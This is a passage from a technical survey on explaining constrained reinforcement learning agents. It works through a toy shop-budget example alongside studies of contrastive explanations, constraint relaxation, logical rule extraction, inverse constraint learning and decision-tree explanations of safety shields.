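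The limit also applies to how often changes happen rather than how many an explanation has to list. Ten changes, each in a state that the agent visits once in 100 episodes, add up to only 0.1 per episode, but describing them may take ten clauses.

### Which requirements exclude one another

All the comparisons so far need a specific foil. Steinmetz, Thiébaux and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Space of SSP Policies via Policy-Property Dependencies*, instead examine trade-offs across all deterministic policies. Each property the user lists requires either that the policy reach some condition with at least a given probability or that its expected cost stay below a given limit. The method finds the smallest sets of properties that no deterministic policy can satisfy together. Removing any property from such a set, or replacing it with a weaker one from the list, makes the rest achievable.

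In their example, an aircraft flies across a grid to an airport, and each move has a one-in-five chance of drifting left. The fastest policy takes 2.45 time units on average. If the expected flight time is limited to 3, no policy has any chance of avoiding a thunderstorm on the way. With a limit of 5, a policy can avoid it with a probability of at most 0.752. A passenger who asks why the plane didn't fly around the storm can therefore learn that the time limit ruled it out for every policy. This answer doesn't require a second training run, and differences between runs can't affect it.

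These explanations require computation and a model of the task. Steinmetz and colleagues prove that, for tasks described compactly, checking whether two or more properties are compatible is harder than finding an ordinary plan, unless the complexity classes EXP and NEXP are equal. Their most successful method finished 497 of 1,047 test cases within 30 minutes each, while a standard planner found the policy most likely to reach the goal in 921. Allowing random choices raised the number of finished cases from 497 to only 609, so most of the added difficulty seems to come from handling several requirements at once.

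In the shop, a conflict between requirements can express opportunity cost without a price. Suppose there are three requirements: use at most 1 unit in any episode, serve a first customer worth 4, and serve a customer worth 10 who comes second after one worth 4. The agent can meet any two of these but not all three. It refuses the first customer to keep the other two requirements. The conflict doesn't show why the agent gave up the second requirement rather than the third, because that choice depends on the rewards.

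### The smallest change that removes a conflict

A user who knows that some goals conflict still doesn't know how far a limit would have to be loosened to achieve them all. Eifler, Frank and Hoffmann (2022), in *Explaining Soft-Goal Conflicts through Constraint Relaxations*, look for minimal ways to loosen a limit that would remove the conflict. Their tasks involve no chance. In the main example, a rover collects samples and can upload the data to a satellite only between times 4 and 6. It can't upload the data for both samples S0 and S2 in the same mission. The explanation is that uploading both would require the window to open 3 time units earlier or close 1 unit later. Both changes are minimal because neither includes the other.

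The method searches through versions of the task with more energy or longer windows, ordered from strict to loose. A version is a minimal answer if the conflict disappears in it but remains in every stricter version. Any plan that works in a strict version also works in a looser one, so the algorithms can reuse earlier results. In tests on seven kinds of task, reusing results was clearly faster than solving every version separately.

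Gupta, Genc and O'Sullivan (2022), in *Finding Counterfactual Explanations through Constraint Relaxations*, similarly study changing constraints as well as dropping them when a user's requirements conflict. Changing a constraint has an advantage over comparing the agent with its unconstrained counterpart, because an owner who learns that "one more unit would have been enough" knows how much more to order.

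Suppose the shop has a hard budget of 1 unit. The first customer, worth 10, took it, and the agent refuses a second customer who is also worth 10. Serving both takes 2 units, so the smallest relaxation of the budget that allows it is one unit. With that extra unit the best policy would serve both, so the shop can truthfully tell the second customer, "We would have served you if we had stocked one more."

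If the agent refuses a first customer worth 4 while the unit is still in stock, the same procedure gives the strange answer that no relaxation is needed, because serving this customer is already possible. To get a useful answer, we have to find the smallest budget at which the *best* policy serves the customer. With 1 unit it waits for the second customer, and with 2 units it serves everyone, so the answer is again one more unit. Unlike the original procedure, this one accounts for opportunity cost, because it tests what the agent would choose rather than what is possible.

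An explanation that mentions only "one more unit" can also mislead. In the earlier example where the first customer pays 3 for one unit and the second pays 5 for two, a shop with 2 units refuses the first customer. It would serve that customer if it had 3 units, but also if it had only 1. A customer who is told only that one more unit would have led to a sale might reasonably conclude that the shop has too little stock.

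With an expected budget, the answer depends on what counts as being served. At a budget of 1, the agent refuses every customer worth 4, and any increase lets it serve a few of them. At 1.5, one of the best policies serves every first customer worth 4, but others don't. The budget must reach 2 before every best policy serves them all. An explanation should therefore specify whether the extra budget would have made the sale possible, likely or certain.

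### Whether comparisons help people

Early research mostly asked people which explanations they preferred. Van der Waa and colleagues showed 82 participants pairs of explanations for the grid task. Participants tended to prefer explanations that covered the whole policy rather than one action, and ones that gave plenty of information. These preferences don't show that participants understood the agent better, and in such a simple grid the reason for a single move may have been obvious without an explanation.

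Sukkerd and colleagues tested understanding more directly by giving each participant a price for each second of travel, each collision and each level of intrusiveness, then asking whether the robot's proposed route was the best one at those prices. Of the 99 people whose answers they analysed, 49 saw only the route and its expected results, while 50 also saw one to three alternatives with an explanation of the trade-off. The odds of a correct answer were 3.8 times as high with the explanation (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 7.1).

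The explanation multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 3.8, which the paper's discussion wrongly describes as making participants 3.8 times more likely to be correct. For a typical participant and question, the paper's model implies that the probability of a correct answer rose from about 68% to 89% when the route matched the participant's prices, and from about 44% to 75% when it didn't. These are large increases, but the task was to judge whether a better route existed, and the explanation showed the most promising candidates. We can't tell from this study whether people would have done as well with a list of alternatives and no explanation.

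*(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) compared two forms of explanation for the same policy. Participants memorised a simple rule for moving through a maze, then used a decision tree to predict another agent's moves. The tree either described the agent's whole policy or gave only its differences from the rule and read "same as" the rule elsewhere.

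People were faster with the complete tree when both trees were large and when the complete tree was smaller. They were not significantly faster with the contrastive tree even when it was smaller. Accuracy didn't differ significantly in any condition. Because 36 of the 87 respondents failed the practice questions, the results apply mainly to people who are comfortable with such tasks. The trees were small enough to fit on a screen, and Narayanan and colleagues expect that much larger complete explanations would be harder to use.

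These two results are compatible. Sukkerd and colleagues gave people information that the control group lacked, and it helped. Narayanan and colleagues compared two ways of giving the same information, and referring to a known policy didn't help. For the shop, "the agent serves everyone, except…" would be easy to use because nobody has to memorise the foil. An unconstrained counterpart with a complicated policy would be a poor reference point for a user who has never seen that policy.

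Comparison seems more useful when people have to choose between policies. Narayanan and colleagues cite a study by Amitai and Amir (2022) in which people chose the better of two agents more effectively when given an explanation of their differences than when given a complete summary of each. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) extends this to people who give an agent feedback and then judge whether the agent has improved. It shows them the old and new policies side by side and compares four ways of choosing the demonstrations. Choosing demonstrations with a striking contrast led to more accurate judgements than the other three methods, and made people less likely to assume that their feedback had helped.

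The choice of episodes matters just as much in the shop. To show how a hard budget of 1 differs from an expected budget of 1, a demonstration has to include an episode with two customers worth 10 each or two worth 4 each, because the agents act identically in all other episodes.

Recent trials have also begun to test other forms of explanation. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a randomised trial with 70 participants on whether people without expertise in AI can identify what caused an agent's unexpected action. Identifying a cause is closer to the question a budget raises than predicting the next move is. But the control group received no explanation, so the trial can't show whether a comparison works better than another explanation of equal length. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) tests explanations of conflicting goals with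 66 participants, who could ask questions in their own words through an interface based on a language model. Every group had explanations, because an earlier study had found that explanations of goal conflicts work better than none.

A related approach keeps the policy fixed and looks for a similar state in which the agent would act differently. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) reports that researchers have so far applied such methods only in simplified environments, such as grid worlds and Atari games. There is even less evidence for agents with budgets. The robot in Sukkerd and colleagues' study had no budget, and the policies in Narayanan and colleagues' maze were randomly generated rules.

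### Does a difference show that the budget was the cause?

For learned policies, a difference between one constrained agent and one unconstrained agent is weak evidence that the budget caused it. Suppose the two disagree in 10% of states, but two agents trained without a budget disagree in 8%. Most of the 10% could then come from chance in training. To separate the budget's effect from chance, we should train several agents with the budget and several without, and change nothing else. If nine out of ten constrained agents refuse a certain customer and none of the unconstrained ones do, the budget is very probably the cause.

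We also have to compare the agents in the same state. A drone with a small battery may take a shorter route, meet an obstacle there and turn left, while its counterpart never meets the obstacle and flies straight on. The budget explains why the drone took the shorter route, but it turned left because of the obstacle, and its counterpart would probably have done the same there.

A budget can also matter even when relaxing it doesn't change the agent's choice. Suppose each sale also needs a box, and the shop has one unit of stock and one box. After the first sale, it refuses the second customer. It would still refuse with another unit of stock, because it would have no box, or with another box, because it would have no stock. Testing one limit at a time would suggest that neither matters. Their effect appears only in a foil that adds both, so a search for the smallest relaxation has to include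 combinations of limits.

Changing the budget before training is a different experiment from changing it while the agent runs. The shop's agent with an expected budget of 1 can refuse customers worth 4 even though it receives no information about the budget. If we retrain it with a budget of 2, it serves them, so the budget shaped the policy. If we only raise the budget on the day, the agent still refuses them, because none of its inputs carries the new limit. The explanation "the agent would have served you if the budget had been larger" is therefore true only if the agent would also have been retrained. An agent with a hard budget that receives the stock level as an input can serve the customer as soon as another unit arrives.

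## Whether logical rules can show what the constraint does

Comparing an agent with its unconstrained counterpart shows which decisions the budget changes, but not under what conditions. Logical rules can state those conditions directly, as in "if the customer is worth 10 and there is stock left, serve". Each condition is a predicate, a named statement that is true or false in each situation. Usually a person chooses the predicates in advance, so the rules can show the budget's effect only if that person thought to include one about the budget.

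### One policy in three vocabularies

The choice of predicates limits how closely rules can match the shop's agent with a hard budget of 1. If the only predicates are the step and the customer's value, rules can reach at most 75% fidelity, the same limit as for any other model with only those inputs.

Suppose we add the predicate "the first customer was worth 4". Two rules now match every decision:

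- Serve at the first step if the customer is worth 10.
- Serve at the second step if the first customer was worth 4.

These rules are short and have a fidelity of 100%, but they use the first customer's value as a proxy for the budget. That value predicts the second decision only because a first customer worth 10 takes the unit. If that customer changes their mind and leaves, the unit is still available and the agent should serve the next customer, but under the rules it refuses.

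Now suppose the predicates cover the remaining budget and the number of steps left, counting the current one:

- Serve if the customer is worth 10 and the remaining budget is at least 1.
- Serve if the remaining budget is at least the number of steps left.

In all other cases the agent refuses. These rules also match every decision, and they remain optimal for any starting budget and any number of customers. No customer is worth more than 10, so the agent gains nothing by saving a unit when a 10 arrives. It also gains nothing by saving one when it has a unit for every remaining customer. If it has fewer units than customers, it has to refuse somebody, and it loses nothing by refusing a 4 now because it will serve everyone once the stock matches the number of customers left. It therefore earns as much as it would if it knew in advance which customers were coming.

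These rules also distinguish the two reasons for refusing a sale. If the remaining budget is 0, the sale is infeasible. If some stock remains but not enough for everyone, the agent refuses a 4 because of opportunity cost.

The rules are this simple only because there are two kinds of customer. Suppose customers are equally likely to be worth 10, 6 or 4. With one unit and two steps left, the agent should refuse a 6, because the next customer is worth 6.67 on average. With two units and three steps left, it should serve a 6, because keeping the second unit would add only 5.56 to the value it can expect later. The shop is one unit short of serving everyone in both cases, so a rule based only on the size of the shortage can't get both right. The single rule "serve if there is stock and the customer is worth at least the local price of a unit" is correct for any mix of customers, but it leaves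 most of the explanation to the price, and a person would need a separate explanation of how that price is determined.

### Learning rules from recorded decisions

In the shop we could work the rules out by hand. For a trained network, one option is inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that finds logical rules to fit a set of examples. Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, apply it to trained agents in four steps:

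1. A person defines predicates for the features of the task and for the agent's actions.
2. The agent runs, and the system records each state together with the action the agent took.
3. The system turns each pair into an example, which lists the predicates that hold in the state, the action that the rules must produce there, and the other actions, which they must not produce.
4. A program called ILASP searches for the shortest set of rules that fits the examples.

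They tried this on three tasks. In Intersection, a car crosses a junction by slowing down, speeding up or keeping its speed. In RWARE, two robots fetch requested shelves in a warehouse. In Simple Adversary, two agents try to keep a third away from a target. One rule they extracted from a warehouse robot is easy to follow: the robot turns right if it is carrying a requested shelf and a delivery point lies to the east.

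None of these tasks had a budget. A collision in Intersection lowers the reward by 5, which is a penalty, not a limit. Warehouse episodes end after 100 steps, but no predicate gives the time left. The closest thing to a remaining budget is the predicate for what a robot is carrying, since a robot that already holds a shelf can't pick up another. When Veronese and colleagues scrambled the values in each predicate and checked how well the rules still matched the robots' actions, this predicate and the one for nearby requested shelves mattered most. The same test could show whether a set of rules relies on a budget predicate.

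If ILASP received only the step and the customer's value for each of the shop's decisions, two examples would contradict each other. Both would describe a second customer worth 10, but with opposite actions, and no rules of the permitted form could fit both. Such contradictions are useful because they show that the predicates leave something out or that the agent chooses at random.

Even with the right predicates, the learner may not be able to express the rule we want. Veronese and colleagues' rules can compare a quantity with a fixed number, such as a distance of at most 1, but not with another quantity. "The remaining budget is at least the number of steps left" would therefore have to be split into separate rules, one for a budget of at least 1 with at most one step left, another for a budget of at least 2 with at most two steps left, and so on. A shop with ten units and ten customers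 would need ten rules instead of one. A designer could define "there is enough for everyone" as a predicate, but would have to know already that this condition matters.

The learner also can't add up what the agent has spent, because each example describes a single moment. The recorded state has to include the running total already, as the augmented state does.

### What four measurements would show about a budget

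Veronese and colleagues also propose four ways to measure extracted rules without asking users. The activation rate of an action $a$ is

$$\alpha(a)=\frac{\text{number of times the agent took } a \text{ and the rules produce } a}{\text{number of times the agent took } a}.$$

Activation rate differs from fidelity because it ignores cases where the rules produce an action that the agent didn't take. In the shop, the rule "always serve" has an activation rate of 100% for serving, but matches only half of the hard-budget agent's decisions.

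In the warehouse, the activation rate of the full rule set rose from about 8% early in training to almost 30% at the end. The paper defines this rate as a sum over the actions, so it is hard to tell what share of decisions it represents, but it is low however it is interpreted. The rate for picking up a shelf rose strongly during training, while the rates for movements barely changed. Veronese and colleagues suggest that this is because a robot can make the same movement in several ways (three left turns equal one right turn), but no other action can replace picking up a shelf.

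Feature coverage is the share of a rule set's conditions that use a given feature. In the shop's rules about stock and steps, the remaining budget appears in two of the three conditions. In the proxy rules, the budget's coverage is zero, even though it causes every refusal. Low coverage is therefore poor evidence that a budget has no influence.

The other two measurements compare two sets of rules. Syntactic distance compares their wording, by taking the combinations of conditions that lead to an action and calculating the share that the two sets don't have in common. Semantic distance compares what the rules produce. For a situation $c$ it is

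$$\delta(c)=1-\frac{|A_1(c)\cap A_2(c)|}{|A_1(c)\cup A_2(c)|},$$

where $A_1(c)$ and $A_2(c)$ are the sets of conclusions that the two sets of rules produce there. The overall distance is the average over many situations.

With one unit in stock, the proxy rules and the budget rules have the greatest possible syntactic distance, 1, but a semantic distance of 0. We have to change the budget to tell them apart by behaviour. With two units, an agent following the budget rules serves everyone, but one following the proxy rules still refuses half of all customers, so the semantic distance rises to 0.5. Veronese and colleagues ran a similar check by testing rules from a small warehouse on recordings from larger and harder ones. Activation rates generally fell, but the rate for picking up shelves stayed fairly high.

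We could also use semantic distance to measure how much a constraint changes a policy, by comparing the constrained agent's rules with those of its unconstrained counterpart. This proposal is untested, since Veronese and colleagues use the distance only to compare different agents and different stages of training. In the shop, the unconstrained agent's only rule is "always serve". It differs from the hard-budget agent in exactly one decision per episode, so the distance is 0.5.

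That number doesn't show why the decisions changed. In half of the episodes, the changed decision is to refuse a first customer worth 4, because of opportunity cost. In the other half, it is to refuse a second customer, because no stock is left to sell. We could separate the two cases by measuring the distance separately for situations with and without stock, but this again requires a predicate for the remaining budget.

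A large distance between rules can also have causes other than the constraint. In Simple Adversary, the two defenders shared a goal, yet their rules ended up almost as far apart as a defender's and the attacker's, probably because each defender covered a different location. The distances also kept changing after the agents' reward had levelled off, so the result of a comparison can depend on when training stops.

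### A network that translates into rules

ILASP describes a policy after training. Baugh, Dickens and Russo (2025), in *Neural DNF-MT*, instead train a network that already has the structure of logical rules. Its inputs are 1 for true and −1 for false, and each node calculates

$$\hat y=\tanh\Big(\sum_i w_i x_i+\beta\Big),\qquad \beta=\delta\Big(\max_i|w_i|-\sum_i|w_i|\Big).$$

The node works like "and" when $\delta=1$ and like "or" when $\delta=-1$. If two inputs each have a weight of 6, β is −6 for an "and" node. When both inputs are true, the total is 12 − 6 = 6, which tanh turns into almost exactly 1. When only one is true, the total is −6 and the output is almost exactly −1. For an "or" node, β is +6, so one true input is enough to bring the output to almost exactly 1.

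The network has a layer of "and" nodes followed by a layer of "or" nodes, one for each action. A final step converts the outputs into probabilities that add up to 1. During training, δ starts small and grows, because the network may fail to learn any rules if the logic is strict from the beginning. The translation into rules then takes four steps:

1. Remove connections whose removal doesn't change the agent's behaviour (for tasks that involve chance, small changes in the action probabilities are allowed).
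2. Replace each remaining weight with −6, 0 or 6. For randomised policies, this applies only to the "and" nodes.
3. Remove unnecessary connections again.
4. Write each node as a rule.

A deterministic policy becomes an ordinary logic program, and a randomised one becomes a program in ProbLog, a language in which a rule can give each action a probability. Baugh and colleagues show both on a short corridor where the left and right actions are swapped at one position. If the agent knows its position, the program selects left at that position and right everywhere else. If the agent observes only the walls beside it, it cannot distinguish that position from the next one. The program then gives left a probability of 0.581 and right 0.419 whenever there is no wall on either side.

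The corridor agent no longer needs to randomise once it knows its position, but the shop agent with an expected budget of 1.2 still does, even when it observes everything. A ProbLog program could describe the shop agent's policy exactly: the agent serves every 10 and serves a 4 with probability 0.2. But the program wouldn't show where the 0.2 comes from, or whether the agent randomises to use up a budget or to make up for a missing input.

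The translation can also exceed a budget that the original policy met. If removing connections changed the probability from 0.2 to 0.25, the average cost would rise from 1.2 to 1.25, which is over budget, even though the two policies would behave almost identically. Anyone who wants to replace the network with the extracted rules should therefore measure the rules' cost as well as their fidelity.

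Baugh and colleagues tested the method on several corridors, the card game Blackjack, a taxi task and a corridor with doors, none of which had a budget. In Blackjack, translating the randomised policy lowered its win rate from 42.2% to 40.8%. The share of states in which its most likely action differed from a reference policy's rose from 20% to 28%. In the corridor with doors, 26 of 32 training runs learned to reach the end, and 25 of these produced logic programs that reached it in the fewest possible steps.

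The remaining run failed in step 2. One of its "or" nodes had very different weights for three conditions, and making the weights equal caused the program to choose two actions at once. Budgets could make this failure more common, because an agent that saves a resource has to weigh the value of acting now against how much is left. In the taxi task, the only input is a single number that combines the positions of the taxi and the passenger with the destination. Baugh and colleagues couldn't train their network on this input directly and had to copy the policy of an ordinary network instead, and the resulting rules sometimes failed to finish the task. Encoding the remaining budget in such a number as well would probably make short rules even harder to find.

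Randomised policies can also produce very long programs, because each possible combination of "and" nodes gets its own rule. Ten such nodes can produce up to 1,024 rules.

This approach lets a person edit a deterministic program and convert it back into a network. Baugh and colleagues changed how the corridor with doors ends and edited the rules to match, and the resulting agent completed the new task without further training. A shop owner could similarly change "at least 1" to "at least 2" in a rule about stock to keep one unit in reserve. If the agent then refused a sale it would previously have made, the owner would know that the rule controls the decision.

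The network can also form its own predicates from complex observations, which makes it less dependent on hand-chosen ones. In the corridor with doors, these predicates had names such as "a_5" and "a_8", and a separate procedure had to find a possible definition for each in terms of what the agent observes. An agent might form a useful predicate for its budget, but somebody would still have to recognise that the predicate described the budget.

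### Rules about whole episodes

The rules so far apply to one moment at a time, but a budget covers an entire episode. Temporal logic can describe episodes because it adds operators such as "eventually" and "always". *Neuro-Symbolic Generation of Explanations for Robot Policies with Weighted Signal Temporal Logic* (Yuasa, Sreenivas and Tran, 2026) uses a version in which each predicate compares a measured quantity with a threshold and has a weight for its importance. Its system, TLNet, searches for a formula that combines a task the robot eventually completes with a constraint it always satisfies.

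TLNet starts from 500 episodes of the trained robot and 500 of a robot that moves at random. It discards predicates that behave alike in both sets and trains a small network to tell the sets apart. It then repeatedly removes the smallest weights until a short formula remains. For a robot that has to reach a goal without being caught by a chaser, 7 of 10 runs produced the formula "eventually reaches the goal, and never touches the chaser".

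Across seven scenarios, TLNet's formulas classified between 87% and 99% of episodes correctly. This accuracy is weak evidence that the constraint part of the formulas is right. In the task with the chaser, TLNet reached 97%, but two rival methods reached 96% even though their most frequent formula was only "eventually reaches the goal". A robot that moves at random rarely reaches the goal, so the task part of a formula is enough to identify that robot.

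To find the effect of a budget, we should replace the random robot with the unconstrained counterpart. In the shop, the formula "there is never more than one sale" is true in every episode of the hard-budget agent and false in every episode of the unconstrained one, so it separates them perfectly. Each predicate depends on the state at one moment, so the state has to include the number of sales so far. With an expected budget of 1, no formula separates the two agents perfectly. When both customers are worth 10, the budgeted agent makes two sales, as its unconstrained counterpart does. Its limit applies to the average over many episodes, which no formula about a single episode can express.

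Behavior that an agent always shows also needn't come from a constraint. The hard-budget agent never serves a first customer worth 4, but it does this by choice. In Yuasa and colleagues' version of capture-the-flag, the agents learned from rewards and penalties alone, so the "always" part of each formula describes behavior that led to higher reward. For example, the agent learned to keep away an opponent that went straight for the flag.

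The weights can show differences in priority. Keeping the opponent off the flag had a weight of 0.70 against the opponent that always went for it, but 0.56 against one that sometimes fought instead. But TLNet gives the task and the constraint equal weight by design, so the formula can't show how much of the task the agent would give up to respect the constraint.

In another scenario, a robot arm had to push a block to a target without disturbing an obstacle. TLNet identified the task but missed the rule that the gripper shouldn't touch the obstacle. Yuasa and colleagues think this is probably because the gripper rarely touched the obstacle in the recorded episodes.

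### Writing down the constraint instead of the policy

We can also leave the policy as it is and look for rules that describe only the constraint. If we know both the constraint and the reward, together they should explain the rest of the agent's behaviour. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021) recover constraints from the behaviour of an expert that respects them. In their example, an expert takes the longer of two bridges because a lion is on the shorter one. An observer who knows that the expert wants to arrive quickly, but doesn't know about the lion, can infer that something rules out the shorter bridge.

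Their method trains an agent to maximise reward under the constraints found so far, then tightens the constraints wherever the agent does something the expert avoids, and repeats these two steps. An extra term in the objective favours small sets of constraints. The method looks only for actions that the expert may never take in a given state, whatever happened earlier, so it doesn't cover budgets above zero.

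This limitation would produce a badly wrong answer in the shop. Suppose the expert has a hard budget of 1 and we record only the step and the customer's value. The expert sometimes sells to second customers of both kinds, so we can't forbid either sale. The only sale it never makes is to a first customer worth 4. Forbidding that sale would rule out something the budget allows, and an agent that obeyed the rule would still sell two units whenever the first customer was worth 10. The derivation also assumes a deterministic task, so this example concerns the form of constraint the method looks for and doesn't test the algorithm itself.

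The same approach works much better if the recorded state includes the stock. One rule, "never sell when the stock is 0", is then enough to explain all the agent's choices. Given this rule and the reward, the best policy already refuses a first customer worth 4. The smallest set of constraints therefore forbids the infeasible sale but not the sale that the agent refuses because of its opportunity cost.

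Anwar and colleagues tested their method on simulated robots that had to stay out of a forbidden area. Agents trained with the recovered constraints performed as well as the expert, and the constraints also worked for robots with different bodies or goals. Two simpler methods also prevented violations on the new robots, but the robots earned less reward than a robot that ignored the constraints, probably because the methods had forbidden too much. But a neural network stores the recovered constraints, so a person can't read them.

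*Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2023) presents a method for learning constraints that people can read from an expert's demonstrations. A one-class decision tree divides the measured features into ranges that contain the expert's behaviour, and everything outside these ranges counts as a violation. The method writes the violations as a logical formula and trains a new agent with a cost of 1 for each one. It then removes the parts of the formula that this agent rarely violated during training. In a simple navigation task, this reduced the formula from six clauses to one, which describes a single forbidden area.

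The tree is built without using the reward, so it doesn't distinguish between what the expert couldn't do and what the expert chose not to do. In the shop, serving a first customer worth 4 and selling without stock would both fall outside the expert's ranges. Whether the later pruning removed the unnecessary rule against serving that customer would depend on how often the new agent tried such sales.

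Recordings of real drivers on German highways produced a similar problem. Baert and colleagues obtained sensible rules about speed and distance from them, but also one that would push a car towards the left or middle lane, which they doubt is desirable. Constraints learned from one task could also be too strict for another. A simulated robot that had to reach a goal earned an average reward of 13.9 with constraints learned from that task, but only 0.5 with constraints learned from a robot pushing a box.

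### Limits that leave no trace in behaviour

An agent behaves the same with a limit that doesn't bind as with no limit. In a shop with two customers, budgets of 2, 3 and 100 all lead to serving everyone, so no recording of the agent, however long, can show which of these budgets it had, or whether it had one. Baert and colleagues' pruning removes rules about areas that a reward-seeking agent has no reason to enter. This shortens the formula but also removes any real limits in those areas, which could start to matter once the reward changes.

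A limit that binds can sometimes be recovered exactly. *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization* (2023) considers limits of the form $c\cdot x\le d$, where $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers describing the state, $d$ is known and $c$ is not. It proves that $n$ linearly independent states in which the limit binds are enough to find $c$.

For example, suppose a limit of 12 applies to a weighted sum of a robot's speed and load. If the limit binds at a speed of 4 with no load, and at a speed of 2 with a load of 3, then the weights must be 3 for speed and 2 for load. The method requires knowing how many limits there are and where each one binds, which the paper calls strong assumptions.

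When a limit binds, an observer can detect it from the agent's behaviour but may be unable to infer the reward. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an example with two actions, in which the expert may choose the better one at most three quarters of the time. The expert prefers some randomness, so without the limit, how often it chose the better action would depend on the difference in reward. With the limit, any difference above about 1.1 leads to the same behaviour, so an observer can't tell a difference of 2 from one of 100.

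An unknown part of the reward can also be mistaken for a constraint. If the shop's agent serves every 10 and refuses every 4, it may have an expected budget of 1. Or it may have no budget but lose 5 on each sale to handling costs we don't know about, so that selling to a 4 is unprofitable. Its behaviour is the same in both cases, just as it is when we replace a budget with a price. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that methods in this field therefore generally assume a known reward and look for the smallest set of constraints that fits the behaviour.

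Most of these methods look for forbidden states or actions. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) describes its method as the first to recover limits on cumulative cost, the kind an expected budget sets. The method requires a known reward and can learn only one constraint. According to the paper, if the expert makes mistakes, the method would probably find a different constraint under which those mistakes are optimal. A shopkeeper who sometimes overlooked a customer worth 10 could appear to have a smaller budget.

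### Do budgets make the rules longer?

If a budget makes a policy harder to explain, we might expect its rules to be longer. In the shop this is sometimes true.

| Budget | Rules for serving a customer | Number of conditions |
|---|---|---|
| None | Always serve | 0 |
| Expected budget of 1 | Serve if worth 10 | 1 |
| Expected budget of 1.2 | Serve if worth 10; serve with probability 0.2 if worth 4 | 2 |
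| Hard budget of 1 | Serve if worth 10 and the budget is at least 1; serve if the budget is at least the number of steps left | 3 |
| Hard budget of 0 | Never serve | 0 |

The last row shows that a tight budget can also make the rules shorter, because it leaves the agent little choice. None of the tasks studied by Veronese, Baugh, Yuasa and their colleagues had a budget, so their experiments can't show which effect is more common in learned policies.

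A fair comparison would have to give both agents the same predicates and require the same fidelity. If the fidelity could differ, we could describe the hard-budget agent with the rule "serve if worth 10", which has a single condition and is right 75% of the time. That rule would look no more complicated than the rules for the agent with an expected budget of 1, but only because it leaves out every decision that depends on the stock.

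## Explaining the component that enforces the limit

Rules for a whole policy have to describe both how the agent pursues its goal and how it stays within its limit. If a separate component enforces the limit, we can explain each part separately. In the shop with a hard budget of 1, a mask could remove "serve" whenever the stock is 0. That rule describes the mask completely, even if the network that chooses between customers is opaque.

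Designers usually build the enforcing component from a written limit and a model of the task, so an explanation can match the component exactly, while rules extracted from a trained network may only approximate the network. But most enforcing components are far larger than the shop's mask, and a person can't read them directly.

### How a shield decides what to block

*Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* studies shields that are lookup tables, with a list of allowed actions for every state. Computing the table requires a model of the parts of the task that matter for safety, a requirement such as "never reach an unsafe position within 30 steps", and a threshold ε for acceptable risk. The risk of a state is the probability of breaking the requirement within $h$ steps if the agent acts as safely as possible. The risk of an action is the average risk of the states it can lead to:

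$$\text{risk}(s,a,h)=\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\text{risk}(s',h-1).$$

Comparing these risks with the threshold gives four classes of state:

- **Safe:** every action has a risk of at most ε, and the shield allows them all.
- **Critical:** some actions exceed ε, and the shield blocks those.
- **Dangerous:** every action exceeds ε, although nothing has gone wrong yet. The shield allows only the least risky action.
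- **Unsafe:** the agent has already broken the requirement, and the shield allows nothing.

The threshold applies to each action separately, so small risks can add up. With a threshold of 7.5%, an agent could take ten actions in a row that each have a 5% chance of causing an accident, which makes the total chance of an accident about 40%. The claim that the shield keeps the risk below 7.5% therefore holds for each action, but not necessarily for the whole episode.

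### From one large tree to three small ones

A decision tree can make the table readable, but it grows quickly when the shield allows several actions at once. It has to give the whole set of allowed actions for each state, while a tree for an ordinary policy needs only one action. In the paper's highway task, a car has five actions (changing lanes to the left or right, accelerating, braking and doing nothing), which can form 31 non-empty sets. If braking is allowed in two states but accelerating in only one of them, the shield's tree has to separate the two states.

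The method therefore divides the explanation into three levels:

1. One tree sorts all states into the four classes.
2. If the current state is critical or dangerous, a second tree shows which actions the shield allows there. It covers only the states in the same leaf of the first tree.
3. If the user asks about a blocked action, a third tree shows the most likely ways in which it leads to a violation, even if the agent takes the safest available action at every later step. The method adds paths until their combined probability reaches the threshold.

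In the paper's example, a car is at position 3 and an obstacle is at position 7. The first tree classifies the state as critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres. The second shows that the car may only brake, because the distance is less than 5 metres. The third shows that if the car kept its speed, it would reach position 5, where even braking would lead to a collision within two steps. The third tree is a contrastive explanation, with the blocked action as its foil.

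The table compares the number of entries in each shield with the number of nodes in the trees.

| Task | Shield entries | Single tree | Level 1 tree | Average level 2 tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
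| Aircraft taxiing | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |
| Aircraft taxiing, slippery ground | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 |

Most of the reduction comes from using a tree, rather than from the hierarchy. The hierarchy helps most in the hardest task, where reading one tree from each of the first two levels means reading about 102 nodes instead of 555. In three of the six tasks, the two trees together are larger than the single tree, though by at most three nodes.

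The complete hierarchy isn't necessarily smaller either. A tree with 57 nodes has 29 leaves, and if 12 or more of them are critical or dangerous, the full set of trees has more nodes than the single tree. The hierarchy helps because a person can read only the part that applies to the current situation.

Keeping the trees small also requires good predicates, such as the distance to the nearest car. In the three-lane task with variable speed, much of the tree's size comes from special cases in which the car can move into the right lane and still brake in time. A predicate for these cases would make the tree much smaller, but someone would have to know about the cases first. In another task, an agent crosses slippery ice with holes in it. The trees stayed small when holes covered about 4% of the grid but grew when they covered 20%, because several holes close together make it harder to separate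 critical squares from dangerous ones.

The first two trees match the shield perfectly, but the shield is reliable only if its model is accurate. Shielded agents crashed a few times while training on the three-lane highway because the model was slightly inaccurate, and a tree built from that shield would have listed the fatal actions as allowed. The paper measures explainability by tree size and has no user study, so we don't know how well people understand the trees.

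### Where a budget fits

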